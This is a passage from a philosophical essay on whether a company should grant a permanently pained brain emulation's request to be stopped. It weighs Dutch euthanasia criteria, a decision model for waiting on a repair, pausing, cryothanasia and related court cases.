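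The engineers may then have another candidate, and another after that. Each delay could be reasonable on its own, but together they could add up to years. The 53 psychiatrists' limit on the number of treatments was meant for patients, but it would be useful here too. Tripi and colleagues say that evolving treatments are one reason irremediability is hard to judge, and conclude that the judgment has to be dynamic and specific to each case. An old refusal of an instance's request should therefore not stand by default, and the company should need new evidence each time it refuses again.

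The prospect of a cure is strongest when the engineers have already repaired the same fault in another emulation and have set a date for this one. Suppose they can patch this emulation in place in three weeks, and the other emulation has been free of pain for a year. All three Dutch conditions are then probably met, and a Dutch doctor in a comparable position would have to refuse the request for now.

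The instance could still insist on stopping at once. Whether the company should agree depends on whether a competent request is enough by itself. Davis and Mathison think it is. Canadian law would also be more favorable to the instance, since relief counts only if the patient finds it acceptable, though practitioners would still have to find the condition incurable. On the Joint View and in Dutch practice, the prospect of a life without pain after three more weeks would be a strong reason to refuse.

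Small changes to the case can reverse that answer. If the repair is scheduled for eight years from now, eight years of severe pain is hardly a reasonable wait. The earlier success is weaker evidence if the other emulation had the same symptom from a different cause. And if the repair is a rollback that would erase four years of the instance's life, the instance may decide it is not worth it, especially if it has formed friendships in that time. Patients may decline a treatment because of its side effects, and the loss of four years is a serious side effect.

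The date can also pass without a repair. The company then loses its reason for refusing, which was that relief would come that day. It might have a good explanation and a new date two weeks later. But by the third or fourth new date, an assessor should treat the repair as still under research, whatever the company calls it.

### Repairs that the makers can promise

The company both controls the pace of the repair and made the mistake that caused the pain.

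The mistake doesn't affect the prospects of repair. A wrongly set pathway is equally hard to repair whether the modeller was careless or careful, and the Dutch criteria don't include who caused the patient's illness. The mistake does affect what the company owes. It should pay for the search for a repair, and probably for the best pain relief it can find. But because it owes these things to the instance, the instance can decline them. Similarly, a surgeon who has botched an operation should offer to correct it, but feeling responsible doesn't entitle her to make the patient accept a second operation.

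The company's control over the repair is a bigger problem. Suppose a research programme were enough to defeat a request. The instance asks to stop, and the company announces a programme. An assessor finds that a repair is under active research and refuses the request. Two years later the programme has produced nothing and the instance asks again, so the company announces a more promising method. No single refusal looks outrageous, but the company can keep prompting them indefinitely, because no illness will end the instance's life in the meantime. It could do this to every emulation it had made, at little expense.

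This can happen even if the company's engineers sincerely believe in each new method, and a programme with only two people and a budget line still looks like research to outsiders. A test that any sincere hope of a cure can satisfy therefore gives the instance very little protection.

Van den Ende and Asscher report that Dutch psychiatric patients can wait up to two years to start discussing a euthanasia request with a psychiatrist at the Euthanasia Expertise Center, which takes on cases that other doctors refuse. They call these waits unjustifiable for people who already find their suffering unbearable and beyond relief. A shortage of willing psychiatrists causes the waits, and nobody gains from them. A company might well gain from delay if it was learning from the instance or wanted to avoid admitting failure. But a wait for a repair can end in a good life, whereas Van den Ende and Asscher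 say that time on the waiting list serves no purpose. So their criticism applies in full only to a wait that the company could have shortened or that has little chance of ending in a repair.

Refusal also constrains an instance more than it does most patients, because an instance without a stop button can't kill itself. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* reports that, of 1,308 people who had asked the Dutch centre for help because of psychiatric suffering, eight killed themselves after it rejected their requests. Schuklenk uses the risk of violent suicide as an argument for granting such requests. A company would never face that pressure from an instance, so it could go on refusing for decades without any visible consequence.

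An assessor could make it harder for a company to block a request with an announcement by accepting only research results as evidence of a coming cure. These would include the repair of another emulation with the same fault or a successful test on an animal emulation, but not a new department or a larger budget. The company would also bear the burden of proof. Young already places that burden on anyone who denies that an adult's choice is competent, and it seems reasonable to extend it to anyone who claims that a cure is near, particularly if they have all the data.

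This rule would sometimes let a company stop an instance that could have been repaired. A company might start an honest programme the day after a request and find a repair six months later, after the assessor has allowed it to stop the instance. The instance would have lost a life it might have loved. Someone who thinks this is the worst possible mistake will want the assessor to count promises as well as results, but then a company could block any request by promising a repair, and instances with no real prospect of repair would have to wait along with the few that have one.

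The company could also abuse its control in the other direction. Stopping the instance would be much cheaper than repairing it, so the company could cancel the research, delete the brain images to save on storage, and then agree with the instance that no reasonable alternative exists. Refusing the request because the company could have done more would punish the instance for the company's failure. The instance's pain is just as bad, and its chance of relief just as poor, whether the company was unlucky or stingy. If the company should have spent more, a regulator can fine it or make it pay somebody else to do the research.

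## Weighing the suffering of the wait against the life after repair

The Dutch committees have never specified how long the "reasonable period" within which relief must come is. No single limit could suit every faulty emulation, but we can work out what the limit should depend on. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and covers what is good or bad for the instance itself. Someone who thinks a competent request is enough to decide the matter won't need the model, except perhaps as advice to the instance.

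### A model of the wait

The model has five quantities:

- *p* is the current probability that anyone can repair the fault at all.
- λ is the yearly chance of a repair if the fault is repairable.
- *V* is how good the life after repair would be for the instance.
- *s* is how bad one subjective year of its present suffering is.
- *r* is the running speed, in subjective years per calendar year.

*V* and *s* must be on the same scale. If *s* is 1, the unit is one year of the pain, and *V* = 30 means the life after repair would be just good enough to make up for thirty such years. Stopping the instance counts as zero because it would then experience nothing more, good or bad.

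Suppose the company runs the instance for one more day. The chance of a repair that day is *p* times λ times the length of a day in years. A repair is worth *V*, so the expected gain is *p*·λ·*V* times the length of the day. The instance also suffers that day, at a cost of *s*·*r* times the same length. The length cancels out, so waiting pays only while

*p*·λ·*V* > *s*·*r*

Looking one day ahead is enough because *p* can only fall while no repair comes. Once another day isn't worth its pain, no later day will be either, unless new evidence appears.

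Dividing both sides by λ·*V* shows that waiting is still worthwhile only if *p* is at least *s*·*r*/(λ·*V*). With λ = 0.1, *V* = 30, *s* = 1 and *r* = 1, this threshold is 1/3. If the assessor puts the chance that the fault is repairable at 0.3, the company should stop the instance now. If the assessor puts it at 0.5, waiting is better for the instance, but only for a time.

The value of *p* falls because each repair removes a repairable instance from those still in pain. If 500 of a thousand instances with faults like this one are repairable, engineers working at a rate of 0.1 a year repair about 48 in the first year. Of the 952 still in pain, 452, or 47.5 percent, are repairable. After 6.9 years, the engineers have repaired 250, and 250 of the 750 still in pain, or a third, are repairable. The engineers are then making about 25 repairs a year, and each offsets 30 years of pain, so the yearly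 gain equals the 750 years of pain that the remaining instances suffer each year.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. If *p*₀ is the starting probability, the odds that the fault is repairable after *t* years without a repair are

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × e^(−λ*t*)

A starting *p* of 0.5 means odds of 1, and the threshold of 1/3 means odds of 1/2. So e^(−0.1*t*) has to fall to 1/2, which takes (ln 2)/0.1, or about 6.9 years.

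| Years without a repair | Probability that the fault is repairable | Expected gain per further year | Suffering per further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 6.9 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 |

Even the best possible wait has only a small expected benefit. It has a 25 percent chance of ending in repair, for an expected gain of 7.5, and the expected suffering is about 6 years, since some instances are repaired early. The net gain is about 1.5, equivalent to avoiding a year and a half of pain. Waiting up to 16 years has the same expected value as stopping at once, and waiting up to 20 years is worse.

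### Why the wait has an end date

In the model, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, because each further year brings as much pain as the last and a smaller chance of relief. The argument from future cures implies that the instance should wait for as long as a repair remains possible, which in the model is forever, because *p* never reaches zero.

For the same reason, the total chance of a repair here can't exceed the starting *p*, even if the emulation could run forever. In the earlier calculation, an emulation that could run for 500 years was almost sure to see a repair because the yearly chance stayed fixed despite repeated failure.

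When the company stops the 750 remaining instances at the 6.9-year end date, 250 of them have faults that somebody would eventually have repaired. Nobody can tell which 250, so saving them would mean keeping all 750 running, and the other 500 would be kept in pain even though they would never be repaired.

New evidence can change the date. If the same repair works in an emulated mouse, *p* may rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the date has to be recalculated. If the repair the engineers think most promising fails, *p* may immediately fall below the threshold. Hoping for the same repairs for another year doesn't change the date, because the calculation already includes the chance that they will work.

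A company that wants the instance to wait might exaggerate λ, but a higher λ also commits the company to giving up sooner if the repair doesn't come. If repairs to repairable faults arrive at a rate of one a year, the threshold drops to 1/30, but a year without a repair is then strong evidence that the fault isn't repairable. If the probability that the fault is repairable starts at 0.5, the wait should end after about 3.4 years, which is earlier than at the slower rate.

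Understating λ has a more direct effect. At a rate of 0.05, the threshold is 2/3, so an instance with a *p* of 0.5 should stop at once. If halving the number of engineers halves the rate of progress, a company could produce that result by moving half the team to another project.

The model also assumes the pain is constant. If the pain wears the instance down, so that each year is 10 percent worse than the last, the best wait falls from 6.9 years to about 2.7. If the instance partly gets used to the pain, the best wait is longer.

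### Keeping the choice open

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the worth of keeping a choice open while information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that somebody could clear for farming. People know roughly what the crops would be worth, but they don't know what the forest contains, and it might hold very valuable genetic information. They can't undo clearing it, but if they wait, they may find out what is there and can still clear it later.

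Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing a decision if one can use what one learns in the meantime, minus the value of postponing it if one can't.

For example, suppose the engineers need a year to test their only idea. It has a 10 percent chance of working, and if it fails, the pain will go on for another fifty years unless the company stops the instance. As before, a year of pain counts as 1 and the life after repair as 30. If the company can act on the result, waiting is worth −1 + 0.1 × 30, which is 2. If it postponed but had to commit today to what it would do afterwards, its best plan would be to stop the instance at the end of the year whatever the result, which is worth −1. Carrying on regardless would be worth about −43. The quasi-option value is therefore 2 − (−1), or 3. Stopping today is worth 0, so waiting for the result is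 better for the instance.

The fifty years of pain don't affect that answer. If the result were bad, the company would stop the instance, so nobody would live through those years.

Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, applies this kind of reasoning to suicide and euthanasia. She imagines a patient with a 90 percent chance of a painful future and a 10 percent chance of a largely symptom-free one. The patient's life would have a total value of 500 if it ended today, 400 with the painful future and 600 with the good one. On average, dying today is better by 80. But a patient who can wait to see how the symptoms develop, and still choose to die then, risks only the suffering in between. In Burri's two-period model, the patient should stay alive if the chance of good news, multiplied by how good it would be, is greater than the badness of the first period. This is the same comparison as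 *p*·λ·*V* > *s*·*r*.

Burri accepts that if a patient is already in despair or anguish, waiting means more suffering, and that enough suffering can make it rational to die, especially if a big improvement is unlikely. Waiting also has option value only if the uncertainty will shrink, as the OECD chapter explains, and the patient can act on what they learn.

If the company stops looking for a repair, the absence of one is no longer evidence that the fault can't be repaired, so *p* could stay at 0.5 for decades. The company could then truthfully say that the fault was as likely to be repairable as ever. But λ would be zero or close to it, so the instance would be suffering with little or no chance of benefiting.

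An instance has most reason to doubt the other condition, that the sufferer can still choose to die later. It cannot stop itself, so its later choice depends on the company keeping its word. In the example with a *p* of 0.5, an instance that expected the company to keep it running for more than about 16 years should ask to be stopped now, even though waiting 6.9 years would be worth trying.

A binding end date makes waiting more attractive. Burri makes a similar point about a patient in a coma. The family has a better reason to start life support if doctors could later end the patient's life if the patient wakes into a life not worth living. A company that sincerely wants its emulations to wait for a repair should therefore want an outside body to have the power to shut them down on the agreed date.

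### Running the instance slowly

Everything so far assumes that the instance runs at normal speed. Its makers could slow it down, and the model is very sensitive to this, because the suffering in a calendar year of waiting is *s*·*r*.

At one-hundredth of normal speed, *r* is 0.01 and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/300. If *p* starts at 0.5, the odds have to fall from 1 to 1/299, which takes ln 299/0.1, or about 57 calendar years. The instance experiences about seven months in that time. By the end of the 57 years, the engineers would have repaired nearly all the repairable faults. The instance with a *p* of 0.3, which should stop immediately at normal speed, should now wait about 48.5 calendar years, and would experience just under six months.

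Running the emulation faster weakens the case for waiting. Above three times normal speed, *s*·*r* exceeds λ·*V* in this example, so waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if the fault were certainly repairable.

Slowing the instance shortens its suffering only if subjective time is the right measure. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky write that where the duration of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say that they are not arguing for this principle. Their examples concern fast-running minds. They ask whether an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain should serve a four-year prison sentence in calendar years, which would be thousands of years for the emulation, and whether, if a fast AI and a human are both in pain, it is more urgent to help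 the AI.

Subjective duration here depends on how fast the brain works, not on how long an experience seems to take. A stimulant can make an hour feel longer without changing the brain's speed much. Slowing an emulation slows all its processing equally, including its thoughts and its pain, so it notices a difference only when it looks at the outside world.

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, argues that no existing account of subjective duration makes it plausible that it determines how bad a pain is. In a forum summary of the paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he considers two theories. On the first, an event feels longer when more conscious thought accompanies it. He questions why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts run faster relative to the clock. On the second, experience consists of separate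 frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it has more of them. The only reason he can see for this to matter is that the extra frames might mean pain filled more of the time, in which case the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time.

Mogensen rejects the common reply that the computer's speed can't matter to a simulated person because they couldn't tell whether it was running fast or slow. A continuous two-second pain is surely worse than a one-second pain, even when each instant of one feels the same as the corresponding instant of the other.

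If he is right, each calendar year at one-hundredth speed is a full year of pain, so running the instance slowly does not help it. The threshold goes back to 1/3, and the best wait is again 6.9 years. A company that ran the instance slowly for 57 years would then have put it through 57 years of pain while believing this was kind. Someone who thought the two views equally likely and weighted them by probability would count each calendar year as about half a year of pain and wait about 16 calendar years.

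A commenter on the summary pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the gaps between steps but doesn't slow the signals inside it. Those gaps may matter no more than time spent unconscious. If so, the instance is free of pain for most of the 57 years, even in calendar time. Whether such a gap interrupts an experience or is part of it is an open question.

Engineers might be able to avoid the dispute by running the instance at normal speed for one day in every hundred and halting it in between, instead of slowing every step. The average speed would still be one-hundredth of normal, but the instance would be in pain for only one day in a hundred of calendar time, so both measures would give nearly the same answer. The limiting case is a complete pause, with *r* at zero.

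Slow running also affects the other quantities. A slowed instance would hear visitors speak a hundred times too fast and see its friends grow old in what felt like months. Once repaired, it might find that nobody it knew was still alive, which would lower *V*. A slowed instance would also be less useful to the engineers. If they adjusted a setting and asked whether the pain had eased, a ten-second answer would take about 17 minutes, and a trial week would take nearly two years. They could speed the instance up for tests, but each test would then cause some of the pain that slow running was meant to prevent. These effects are unlikely to reverse the advice unless *V* drops very far or the research nearly stops, because with a *p* of 0.5, the expected gain from a calendar year at one-hundredth speed is at first 150 times the suffering.

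### Whether later happiness can make up for the pain

The model puts *V* and *s* on one scale, which assumes that enough later happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. For simplicity, Burri assumes this too, and also assumes that good and bad years count equally whenever they come.

In ordinary medicine, people often act as if the life after treatment can outweigh the suffering before it. They choose chemotherapy or a painful operation for the sake of the years afterwards, and most don't regret it. Someone passing a kidney stone may say they would rather die, and a week later be very glad that nobody acted on it.

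These examples involve pain that was short or that people chose. Dax Cowart's case is closer to the instance's. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned him so badly that he lost his sight and the use of his hands. He repeatedly asked for his excruciating treatment to end so that he could die, and his doctors refused. He later became a lawyer and said that he enjoyed his life, but he maintained that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. One can accept that his later life was worth a great deal to him without accepting that this entitled the doctors to force the treatment on him.

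A stricter view is that some pain is so bad that nothing later can make up for it. In the model, *s* is then effectively infinite, no *p* is high enough, and the instance should be stopped at once. Supporters of this view need to say whether the problem is the pain's intensity or having to endure it year after year. Running the instance slowly would help only with the second problem, since even a minute of pain that intense would be too much. The intensity version is hard to reconcile with the kidney stone example, unless that pain falls below the limit.

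The opposite problem arises if enough good life can outweigh any suffering. An emulation might live for thousands of years after repair. If that makes *V* 3,000 instead of 30, the threshold is again 1/300 and the best wait is again 57 years, but this time the instance runs at normal speed and spends all 57 in agony. A large enough *V* can justify a wait of almost any length, even for a small chance of repair. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the scale, or at least to limit *V*.

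The later life may count for less if a person has less interest in a future self with whom they share little. Burri mentions a theory by the philosopher Jeff McMahan on which the value of a future good to someone now depends partly on how closely they are connected psychologically to the self who would enjoy it. Seven years of severe pain could change an instance a great deal. If this reduced the value of the later life by a third, from 30 to 20, the threshold would rise to 1/2 and the instance with even odds would have no reason to wait. Seven months of experienced time would weaken the connection much less, which is another reason to run the instance slowly. If the repair replaced the instance altogether, so that somebody else received the later good, that good might not count towards *V* at all.

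### Who sets the numbers

Suppose the company and the instance agree that *p* is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, but disagree about how good life after repair would be, which further neuroscience wouldn't settle. The company thinks it would be very good and sets *V* at 100. The instance has forgotten what it is like to enjoy anything and sets *V* at 10. With the company's figure, the wait should last 22 years. With the instance's, the threshold is 1, so the instance shouldn't wait at all.

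Both could easily be wrong. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people misjudge how strong their own and others' feelings will be and how long they will last. They tend to underrate problems that are hard to imagine and that people don't get used to, and the institute thinks chronic pain is one of the most likely examples. So a comfortable engineer, however well-meaning, will probably set *s* too low.

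The instance knows its own suffering, *s*, better than anyone, but it has to guess the value of its life after repair, *V*, while in pain. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whom Burri quotes, think suicidal people often expect a bleak present to continue and overlook the chance that things will change. They suggest a taboo against suicide may help correct this error. Burri disagrees, because a taboo also prolongs the suffering of people who have good reason to die. She would rather relieve the suffering and help people examine whether their situation is as hopeless as it seems.

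That seems the better approach for the instance too. It could ask repaired emulations, if there were any, what their lives were like. Their reports would be evidence about *V*, but much weaker evidence about whether waiting was wise, because the instances that had waited in vain would not be there to give theirs.

Under the Dutch division of labour, doctors judge the prospects and patients judge the suffering. Similarly, independent engineers could estimate *p* and λ, and the instance could set *s* and *V* after hearing the best available evidence. An assessor could question a value that rested on a factual mistake, such as a belief that the repair would erase the instance's memories when it wouldn't. But if the assessor could also replace a value merely because it was unusually low, the company could get the answer it preferred by persuading the assessor to raise it.

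### Giving priority to suffering

Even someone who accepts a single scale may think that preventing a year of agony matters more than creating an equal amount of happiness. The model can include this view by multiplying *s* by a weight. With a *p* of 0.5, a weight of 1.5 is enough to raise the threshold to 1/2 and remove the case for waiting at normal speed. At one-hundredth speed, the weight would have to be 150. A moderate weight on suffering therefore rules out waiting through the 6.9 years of agony, but not through the seven months spread over 57 calendar years.

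Negative utilitarians go further and hold that no amount of happiness can justify avoidable suffering. On one version of this view for end-of-life care, a doctor should choose whatever leads to the least unwanted and unnecessary suffering, and consider happiness only to break ties. Pain can be worth accepting to prevent worse pain, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous foot, but not to make someone more than content. *V* then hardly affects the decision. Stopping the instance ends its suffering and waiting prolongs it, so the instance should be stopped whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.99.

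Applied without exceptions, this rule would require the company to stop an instance whose tested repair was due in an hour, because an hour of pain is more than none. Few people would accept that. Critics also object that the rule seems to favour ending any life that contains some suffering. Its defenders can partly answer these objections by appealing to consent. Suffering that somebody freely takes on, like the pain of getting a tattoo, isn't unwanted in the relevant sense. An instance that chose to wait the hour, or the seven years, would then do nothing wrong, and neither would the company that let it.

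With that exception, the rule mainly restricts the company. It may offer the instance a wait in the hope of a good life, but it may not impose the wait, however large it thinks *V* is. Slowing the instance down reduces the imposed suffering but doesn't make it acceptable. The chance of a good life could decide between waiting and stopping only if the company could eliminate the suffering, because the two options would then be equal in that respect.

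## Pain relief, pausing and the right to refuse them

The company may be able to ease or stop the suffering long before it can repair the fault. It has four stopgaps to consider. If any of them counts as a reasonable alternative, the company could use it as a ground for refusing the instance's request.

| Option | Effect on the pain | How soon | Burden on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulling the pain by editing the model | Partial, and it may not last | Hours or days, once engineers have a suitable edit | Numbness, flatter emotions, perhaps a changed character |
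| Rollback | Complete if the fault is newer than the snapshot | Minutes | Loss of all memories since the snapshot |
| Fill-in | Possibly complete, but unproven | Days for one setting, months for a whole system | Loss of personal traits, and of any memories stored in the replaced part |
| Pause | Complete while it lasts | Immediate | Absence from the world and dependence on whoever keeps the snapshot |

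### Dulling the pain

An edit that removed the pain and changed nothing else would count as a repair. The engineers have looked for one without success. They can silence any signal in the model, but that may not stop the pain, because pain doesn't always depend on incoming signals. Many people who have lost a leg still feel pain where it used to be. An instance whose network had learned from months of pain might go on hurting in the same way.

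They could still try cruder edits, such as weakening the distress that pain causes without changing the sensation. Surgeons tried something similar in the 1940s and 1950s by cutting connections in the frontal lobes of patients with untreatable pain. Many patients said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them, though many also became apathetic. The brain regions that make pain unpleasant are also active in other emotions, so an edit aimed at distress could easily weaken those emotions too.

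Losing all sense of pain might harm an emulation less than a human. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they don't notice the harm, but a hot stove need not damage a virtual body.

Engineers can also undo an edit, which the surgeons couldn't. They could ask the instance to try an edit for a day, then reverse the edit. The instance would be back in pain but have its usual character again, and it could use its memory of the edited day to judge whether living like that was worthwhile. This seems little to ask, at least for the first few edits. If the trial ended most of the pain and left the instance able to think and care about things as before, all three Dutch conditions would probably be met, and refusing the edit could block the request.

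An edit that left the instance permanently unable to think clearly would be different. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees accept that a patient may have good reason to refuse palliative treatment because they don't want to become drowsy or lose consciousness, and they leave that decision to the patient.

Some edits would stop an instance from complaining without relieving its pain. If engineers weakened the links between the pain system and speech, the instance could fall silent while in the same agony. They might also make it so placid that it withdrew its request. An assessor should therefore insist that the instance agree to an edit beforehand, and afterwards check the activity in its pain system as well as what it says.

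### Rollback and fill-in as stopgaps

Rollback gives quick relief if a recent change, such as a bad software update, caused the fault. But every snapshot of the instance in pain contains the weak pathway, so restarting from even the earliest would soon lead to the same trouble.

An emulation rolled back to an earlier state wouldn't remember any request to be stopped that it made after that point. A company that rolled an emulation back every six months could ensure that no request ever lasted long enough to look settled. Agreement beforehand matters even more for a rollback than for an edit, because the emulation can't say afterward what it has lost.

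The obvious way to fill in the weak pathway is to give it an average strength, which the engineers have presumably tried. They could also replace the whole pain system with a typical one, but that would require good data from other brains, and the burden on the instance would grow with the amount replaced. Most people would probably mind having an average sensitivity to pain far less than losing the emotional habits their friends know them by. A fill-in that worked within weeks and left memory and character largely intact would therefore be hard to call unreasonable, but the instance would have a good reason to refuse one that replaced much of the person.

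### What Dutch patients refused

*Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* cites a study in which 56 percent of Dutch patients who had an assisted death for psychiatric suffering had refused at least one treatment. The study, *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016), examined 66 case summaries from 2011 to 2014 that the Dutch committees had put online. Of the 37 patients who had refused treatment, 18 had no motivation for it, 12 were worried about side effects or other harm, and 10 doubted that it would work. Some gave more than one reason.

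The 56 percent figure combines all refusals, whether or not the treatment was a reasonable alternative, so it doesn't show that more than half of these patients passed up something that would have saved them. Most had been through a great deal of treatment, and 26 of the 66 had received electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce brief seizures. One patient with a very long treatment history refused deep brain stimulation, a non-standard treatment that uses implanted electrodes, and another gave it up after a year. Others refused more ordinary treatments, including medication and psychotherapy, and a personality disorder was commonly a factor.

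It also covers only requests that doctors granted, so it can't show how many patients doctors turned away for refusing treatment. The doctors involved disagreed in 16 of the 66 cases, and in 13 of those they disagreed about whether further treatment was futile. The committees found fault with only one of the 110 psychiatric cases reported for those years, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the committees generally defer to the doctor who carried out the procedure. The figure is therefore better evidence of Dutch medical practice than of what doctors should accept.

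An emulation could fear harm from treatment, as a human patient might, because an edit could damage its memory or character in ways nobody foresaw. It could also doubt that the treatment will work, perhaps more strongly than a human patient would, since the engineers' methods have no record of success.

Lack of motivation, the most common reason for refusal, is harder to apply to emulations. Psychotherapy requires a patient's effort, and *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* questions how effective it can be when imposed. An edit or a pause requires no effort from the instance. Being unable to face another treatment would therefore be a fair reason to refuse weeks of tests and interviews, but a much weaker reason to refuse an overnight change to a setting.

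### Sedation and coma under the Dutch rules

The closest medical counterpart to a pause may be palliative sedation, in which doctors reduce a dying patient's consciousness until death. Dutch doctors treat it as normal medical practice if the patient is expected to live no more than two weeks. Some patients refuse it because they want to stay conscious to the end. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees state that it isn't a reasonable alternative in the legal sense, so refusing it generally doesn't rule out euthanasia.

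An instance could cite the Dutch rule on sedation when it refuses a pause. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a paused instance might wake to decades of good life, while a patient under palliative sedation gives up their last days of awareness and gets no later life in return. A company could therefore accept the rule and still argue that a pause is a reasonable alternative.

The committees' rules on coma bear on what happens to the request once the pause has begun. A patient must be conscious of suffering, so in principle a doctor can't perform euthanasia on somebody who isn't, however distressing the family finds the situation. But the committees distinguish several states, assuming that the patient asked for euthanasia earlier:

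| Patient's state | Is euthanasia possible? |
|---|---|
| Irreversible coma | No, because the patient can no longer suffer |
| Irreversible reduced consciousness, with signs of suffering | Yes |
| Irreversible reduced consciousness, without signs of suffering | No |
| Coma or reduced consciousness that doctors induced and can reverse | Yes, even without signs of suffering, if the patient would probably suffer on waking |

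The last row is the relevant exception. Doctors could wake such a patient to check whether the suffering continues, but the committees consider this inhumane if the patient is likely to suffer again. The patient's earlier request, oral or written, is enough.

### The request of a paused instance

A pause would easily meet the first two Dutch conditions because it immediately relieves all the suffering. The instance wouldn't notice the wait, so a repair in twenty years would seem to come as soon as one tomorrow. In the model of the wait, a year of pause adds no suffering, so even a tiny chance of repair makes waiting worthwhile. If the pause had no serious drawbacks, it would be grounds for refusing almost any request to be stopped for good.

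The instance asked the company to stop it because it was suffering, and pausing would also remove that reason. But the instance wouldn't have changed its mind, and it couldn't do so while paused. If only present suffering counted, a company could answer every such request by pausing the emulation and keeping the snapshot forever.

The rule on induced coma prevents this, at least for a time. The makers caused the pause and can reverse it, so the request would remain valid for as long as restarting the instance would bring the pain back. If the snapshot were damaged beyond recovery, the case would be more like an irreversible coma, and granting the request would no longer help anyone. Under the Dutch rules, a request remains valid because the patient could wake, and the company keeps the snapshot for the same reason.

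The company can reasonably reply that the committees wanted to spare patients a pointless awakening into suffering, and weren't considering a patient who would wake up cured. Once the engineers have installed a tested repair in the snapshot, restarting it would probably not bring the pain back, so the exception for induced coma would no longer support the request.

The instance could rely instead on the right to refuse treatment, which doesn't depend on suffering. In 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld damages of $20,000 against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness. She had refused transfusions on a card she was carrying. Her refusal counted even though the transfusion may well have saved her life and she felt nothing at the time. If restarting a repaired instance is a kind of treatment, a competent refusal made before the pause should count too.

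But that refusal might have to remain in force for centuries, and the circumstances behind it could change. Dutch doctors who act on a written request must consider whether the patient's present situation is the one they foresaw. A later engineer could argue that the instance had refused to be restarted in pain and never considered being restarted without it. An instance that wanted its refusal to cover a successful repair would need to say so.

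The instance asked the company to stop running it and never start it again. A pause grants the first request immediately. A paused instance could still receive the same repair, so the possibility of repair doesn't justify keeping the instance running in agony.

A pause would also help while an assessor considers the second request. Dutch doctors sometimes sedate a patient after agreeing to euthanasia, for instance because the drugs haven't arrived. They may then perform it without waking the patient if the patient confirmed the request before being sedated and wanted sedation only for the wait. A company could offer the instance a pause on similar terms. The assessor would have to finish the interviews before the pause, or wake the instance for them and return it to pain.

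### Cryothanasia

Some patients have asked for cryonics, which is very like a pause. Cryonicists can now begin preservation only after a doctor has declared the patient dead, when disease may already have damaged the brain. In *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, Minerva and Sandberg (2017) propose letting terminally ill patients choose to start earlier. They call this cryothanasia and describe it as pausing a life.

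Minerva and Sandberg mainly argue that patients who ask for euthanasia want to end their suffering, and that death is only a side effect. Most would be happy to avoid death if they could also avoid the suffering. Cryothanasia might let them avoid both, so Minerva and Sandberg think the usual objections to euthanasia don't apply to it. They ask anyone who objects to stopping a life even temporarily why the same objection doesn't apply to a medically induced coma.

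They also give a rule for when the gamble is rational. The patient should go ahead only if the ratio of good years they would give up to good years they might gain is smaller than the chance of success. With a 1 percent chance of gaining ten good years, it makes sense to risk up to a tenth of a year in full health, or about five weeks. For a possible gain of 80 years at the same odds, the accepted manuscript gives a limit of eight years, but this seems to be a slip, because 1 percent of 80 years is 0.8 years.

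The rule strongly favours pausing the instance in pain, because it has no good years to lose while the fault lasts. A pause is also much more reliable than cryonics. Nobody has revived a cryopreserved person, but engineers who can run an emulation from a snapshot can presumably stop it and start it again. It is uncertain whether the repair will come and who will have the snapshot by then.

But Minerva and Sandberg defend an option for patients who want it. They argue that doctors would not have too much power, partly because the patient takes the initiative. Andrade and Redondo (2024), in *Is Cryocide an Ethically Feasible Alternative to Euthanasia?*, defend a similar procedure for terminally ill patients who consent. An argument for letting people take this gamble gives little support for forcing it on the instance, which has said that it would rather be stopped.

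Minerva and Sandberg also reject the claim that one should always avoid the irreversible option, a claim a company might use to justify a compulsory pause. They point out that if irreversibility outweighed everything else, surgeons could never remove an appendix.

### Thomas Donaldson's lawsuit

In 1988 doctors found a brain tumour in Thomas Donaldson, a Californian mathematician and cryonicist. He feared that it would destroy his memory and personality before it killed him, so in 1990 he went to court for the right to be cryopreserved while still alive. He also asked the court to protect his helpers from prosecution and to stop the coroner from examining his body. Lawyers often cite the case as *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp*, after the state's attorney general at the time.

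The California Court of Appeal ruled against Donaldson in *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992). The judges expressed sympathy for a man who "wishes to die in order to live", but found no constitutional right to be preserved before death or to have help with suicide. They accepted that Donaldson could take his own life, but would not protect anyone who helped him, because it is hard to judge a helper's motives or rule out undue influence. They thought legislators should deal with the wider problem.

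Unlike Donaldson, who wanted a pause that the law wouldn't allow, the instance wants to be stopped for good, and the company will only pause it. The judges' worry about motives still applies, because a company that offers a pause may have its own reasons for keeping the snapshot.

In its ruling, the California Court of Appeal also distinguished ending life support, which lets a postponed death happen, from killing somebody who isn't on life support. It cited an earlier case in which a court allowed a 28-year-old woman with quadriplegia to refuse tube feeding, although she might have lived another 15 to 20 years. This distinction helps the instance, because its mind runs only while the company's computers run it. Asking the company to switch them off looks more like refusing life support than like what Donaldson wanted.

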